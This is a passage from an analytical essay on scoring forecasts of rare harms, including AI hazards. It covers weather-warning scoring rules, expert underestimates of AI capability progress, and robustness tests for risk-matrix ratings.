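| More than 200 mm | Possible (10–40%) | No | 0.1 |

The total is 0.5. A forecaster who had called all three "unlikely" would have missed the first category at every boundary and scored 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.8.

With these penalties, forecasters lose the fewest points on average by choosing the side of the boundary they believe is correct. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of a flood is 30% and has to choose a side of the 20% boundary. If they choose the higher side, they lose 0.2 points if there is no flood, or 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 on average. If they choose the lower side, they lose 0.8 points if there is a flood, or 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 on average.

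Taggart and Wilke tested the score on a million simulated days with six invented forecasters. The best-informed honest forecaster averaged 0.066 points. One with the same information who exaggerated the risk averaged 0.069, an honest one with less information averaged 0.188, and one who never warned averaged 0.418. The order is right, but the gap between the first two is so small that detecting it would take many real cases.

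Taggart and Wilke also scored three forecasting systems on one day of Tropical Cyclone Jasper in December 2023, using 177 rain gauges in Queensland. A European system did best when every boundary counted equally. An Australian one did better when the score counted only whether a system had given moderate or heavier rain a 10% chance. They therefore want services to set the weights before seeing any results. All three systems mostly missed the heavy rain on one stretch of coast, and a single day is too little to identify the best system.

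### Scoring forecasts of rare harms

An AI developer could adopt this method now. It would need events with observable thresholds, such as "at least ten deaths by the end of 2027", dated forecasts, and someone to count the incidents, as rain gauges measure rainfall. Taggart and Wilke note that even weather services find it hard to get suitable observations of harm.

The larger obstacle is that severe harms are rare. Suppose a panel estimates that an attack will happen once in 10,000 years, but the true rate is once in 100 years. There is a 90% chance that no attack will happen in the next ten years. If none does, the panel will get a perfect score, while a panel that gave the right rate would get small penalties for false alarms.

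Pooling hazards makes a panel's estimates easier to test. If the first panel made the same mistake about 20 independent hazards, there would be an 87% chance of at least one event in ten years. If its estimates were right, the chance would be only 2%, so a single event would be strong evidence against them. But many AI hazards depend on the same model and the same safeguards, so 20 of them may provide much less evidence than 20 independent hazards would.

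Forecasts of milder events can also be checked sooner, and categories such as "at least one death" and "at least ten deaths" let experts forecast mild and severe events on the same scale. But someone who forecasts small attacks well may know little about what it takes to kill a thousand people.

Forecasts of AI hazards are also harder to score than forecasts of rain, because they can prompt safeguards that change the outcome. Suppose experts give an attack a 20% chance, the developer responds with safeguards that cut the chance to 2%, and no attack happens. Counting the 20% as a false alarm would penalise the experts for a forecast that may have prevented the attack. Experts should therefore make a separate forecast for each set of safeguards the developer is considering. The developer can then score the forecast for the set it uses, though nobody will learn whether the others were right.

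Conditional forecasts like these may also be harder to make. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasting systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but that systems tested about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional ones. Past cases can mislead too. Developers may give the most dangerous models the strongest safeguards, and if those models still have the most incidents, the safeguards will look useless or even harmful.

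### How forecasts of AI capabilities turned out

Forecasts of AI capabilities resolve sooner. The largest record of them comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record) answered 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* analyses the 38 questions that have resolved. The table shows the probabilities participants gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

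| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology. Plants that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median expert had expected 0.60 million and the median superforecaster 0.32 million. General pessimism about technology therefore does not explain why they underestimated AI.

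Individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that continued the current trend. The median of the group's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule either. A developer that pays for a panel of experts should therefore also extend the trend line and compare it with the panel's forecasts.

A later survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, found the same bias. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, and the institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

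However, a reader pointed out below the article that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved only one each, but not all the same one, and together they had solved three. The forecast was still far too low, but AI had improved less than the scores suggest.

Other forecasting records are mixed. Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, experts somewhat less, and that leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. But the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast in a survey about 2025 was about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue. One participant, a contributor to the blog Planned Obsolescence,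 was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. The survey also had four questions about the risk categories in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so it is already possible to score forecasts of a developer's capability ratings.

Another forecast can be checked soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of the longest software task that a model will complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours when the institute asked, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026.

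### From capability to harm

An unexpected finding about what models can do justifies changing some estimates of harm. Suppose a panel gave a 10% chance that this year's models could write working attack software, then learns that they can. The probability of that step in the chain leading to harm rises from 0.1 to 1, so the estimated frequency of harm rises tenfold. If experts tend to expect capabilities too late, a developer should also set earlier expiry dates for its calibrations.

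It would be a mistake to multiply every estimate of harm by ten just because experts were too cautious about test scores. That record doesn't cover the other steps, and defenders can use better models too. In the climate forecasts, participants made the opposite error and overestimated how far a technology would spread.

In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. The results so far therefore don't support adopting the most accurate forecasters' estimates of catastrophe over others', though these forecasters may still be good at judging such risks.

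### A test for apparent precision

An organisation with no outcome data can still find out how much a rating depends on the design of its tool. It can change each arbitrary design choice in turn and check whether the hazard stays in the same class.

Suppose a company accepts one expected death a year from all its AI hazards and divides this equally among 20 scenarios, so the limit for each is 0.05 expected deaths a year. Its bands have edges at 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and so on, and yellow again marks the band that contains the limit. The company rates three hypothetical hazards by their most likely outcome.

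| Hazard | Likely outcome | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on hospitals | 2 deaths once a year (2 a year) | 50 deaths once in 10 years (5 a year) |
| Attack on a water supply | 1 death once in 50 years (0.02 a year) | 200 deaths once in 500 years (0.4 a year) |
| Bad advice from a gardening chatbot | 1 death once in 5,000 years (0.0002 a year) | 5 deaths once in 10,000 years (0.0005 a year) |

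The company then makes three changes, one at a time. It moves the band edges to 0.003, 0.03 and 0.3, it divides the limit among 200 scenarios, and it rates the worst outcome instead of the likely one.

| Hazard | Original | Edges moved | 200 scenarios | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on hospitals | Red | Red | Red | Red |
| Attack on a water supply | Yellow | Green | Red | Red |
| Gardening chatbot | Green | Green | Green | Green |

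The hospital and chatbot ratings stay the same under every change. The water supply rating changes each time, so its original yellow reflected the tool more than the hazard. The company should treat that rating as undetermined until it has looked at the choices more closely. Both outcomes are possible, so it should add their expected deaths instead of choosing between them. The total is 0.42 expected deaths a year, which is red with either set of edges and either number of scenarios.

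A rating that passes this test can still be inaccurate, because every version uses the same estimates. The company should therefore also change the estimates by as much as experts could plausibly be wrong. If they underestimated the chatbot's risk by a factor of 100, the same factor as the panel at the start of this section, the true figure would be 0.02 and the hazard would be yellow.

In *Utfallet av riskvärderingsmatriser i va-verkens arbete med HACCP*, Järvegren Meijer, Persson and colleagues (2007) tested a score that the Swedish water industry's handbook recommended for ranking hazards to drinking water. The score multiplies ratings for consequence, frequency and the chance of detecting and fixing the problem. The consequence ratings were 10, 200, 3,000, 40,000 and 500,000. The researchers learned that these came from converting a scale of 1 to 5 into powers of ten, and that the first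 digits "just came along".

The frequency ratings ran from 1 for a problem that could happen every ten years to 5 for one that could happen every day. If two problems were equally easy to detect, a daily one with a consequence of 200 scored 200 × 5 = 1,000, and a once-a-decade one with a consequence of 3,000 scored 3,000 × 1 = 3,000. But a daily problem happens about 3,650 times in ten years. Multiplying each consequence by the number of events in a decade gives 730,000 for the daily problem and 3,000 for the other, which reverses their order.

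Järvegren Meijer and colleagues calculated the score for all 125 combinations of ratings, compared six sets of scales with others from the literature, and found that different scales produced different rankings. They concluded that waterworks must first decide what the ranking is for, and should not apply a seemingly objective ranking mechanically. NHMRC's *Hazard identification and risk assessment*, which is Australian guidance on drinking water, sets a more modest aim for its matrix, saying that it should distinguish very high risks from low ones. Any of the company's settings would make that distinction between the hospital attacks and the gardening chatbot.

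### Whether a doubtful number is better than none

Vatanpour and colleagues advise using a matrix to inform decisions, not to make them, and a number makes that advice easier to ignore. If a manager reads that an attack on the water supply is "unlikely, but we are not sure", she will probably ask why. If she reads "0.02 deaths a year, limit 0.05", she can approve the hazard without asking anything, and she won't learn that the worst outcome alone exceeds the limit eightfold.

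Defenders of numbers reply that the manager relies on an estimate whether or not she states one. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), from the newsletter Telling the Future, says that whoever makes a decision is implicitly forecasting what is likely to happen. Suppose the manager refuses to put a probability on a $1 billion attack next year, and also refuses to spend $1 million on a safeguard that would prevent it. If she goes by expected cost, she has assumed that the chance is below 0.1%. Because she hasn't written that estimate down, an expert who believes the chance is 2% can't challenge it.

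This is a good reason to state the assumption, but not to state it very precisely. The manager's decision depends only on whether the chance is above or below 0.1%. If her staff write "0.04%", they add a claim that the decision doesn't need and that they probably can't defend. "Below 0.1%" is specific enough for the expert to dispute.

Readers may still trust a bound like this too much if they don't know how easily it could change. The company could therefore print the results of its robustness test next to each rating. The entry for the water supply would then show that the likely outcome is within the limit for 20 scenarios but exceeds the limit for 200, and that the worst outcome exceeds both, so a manager would have to ask about the rating before approving it.
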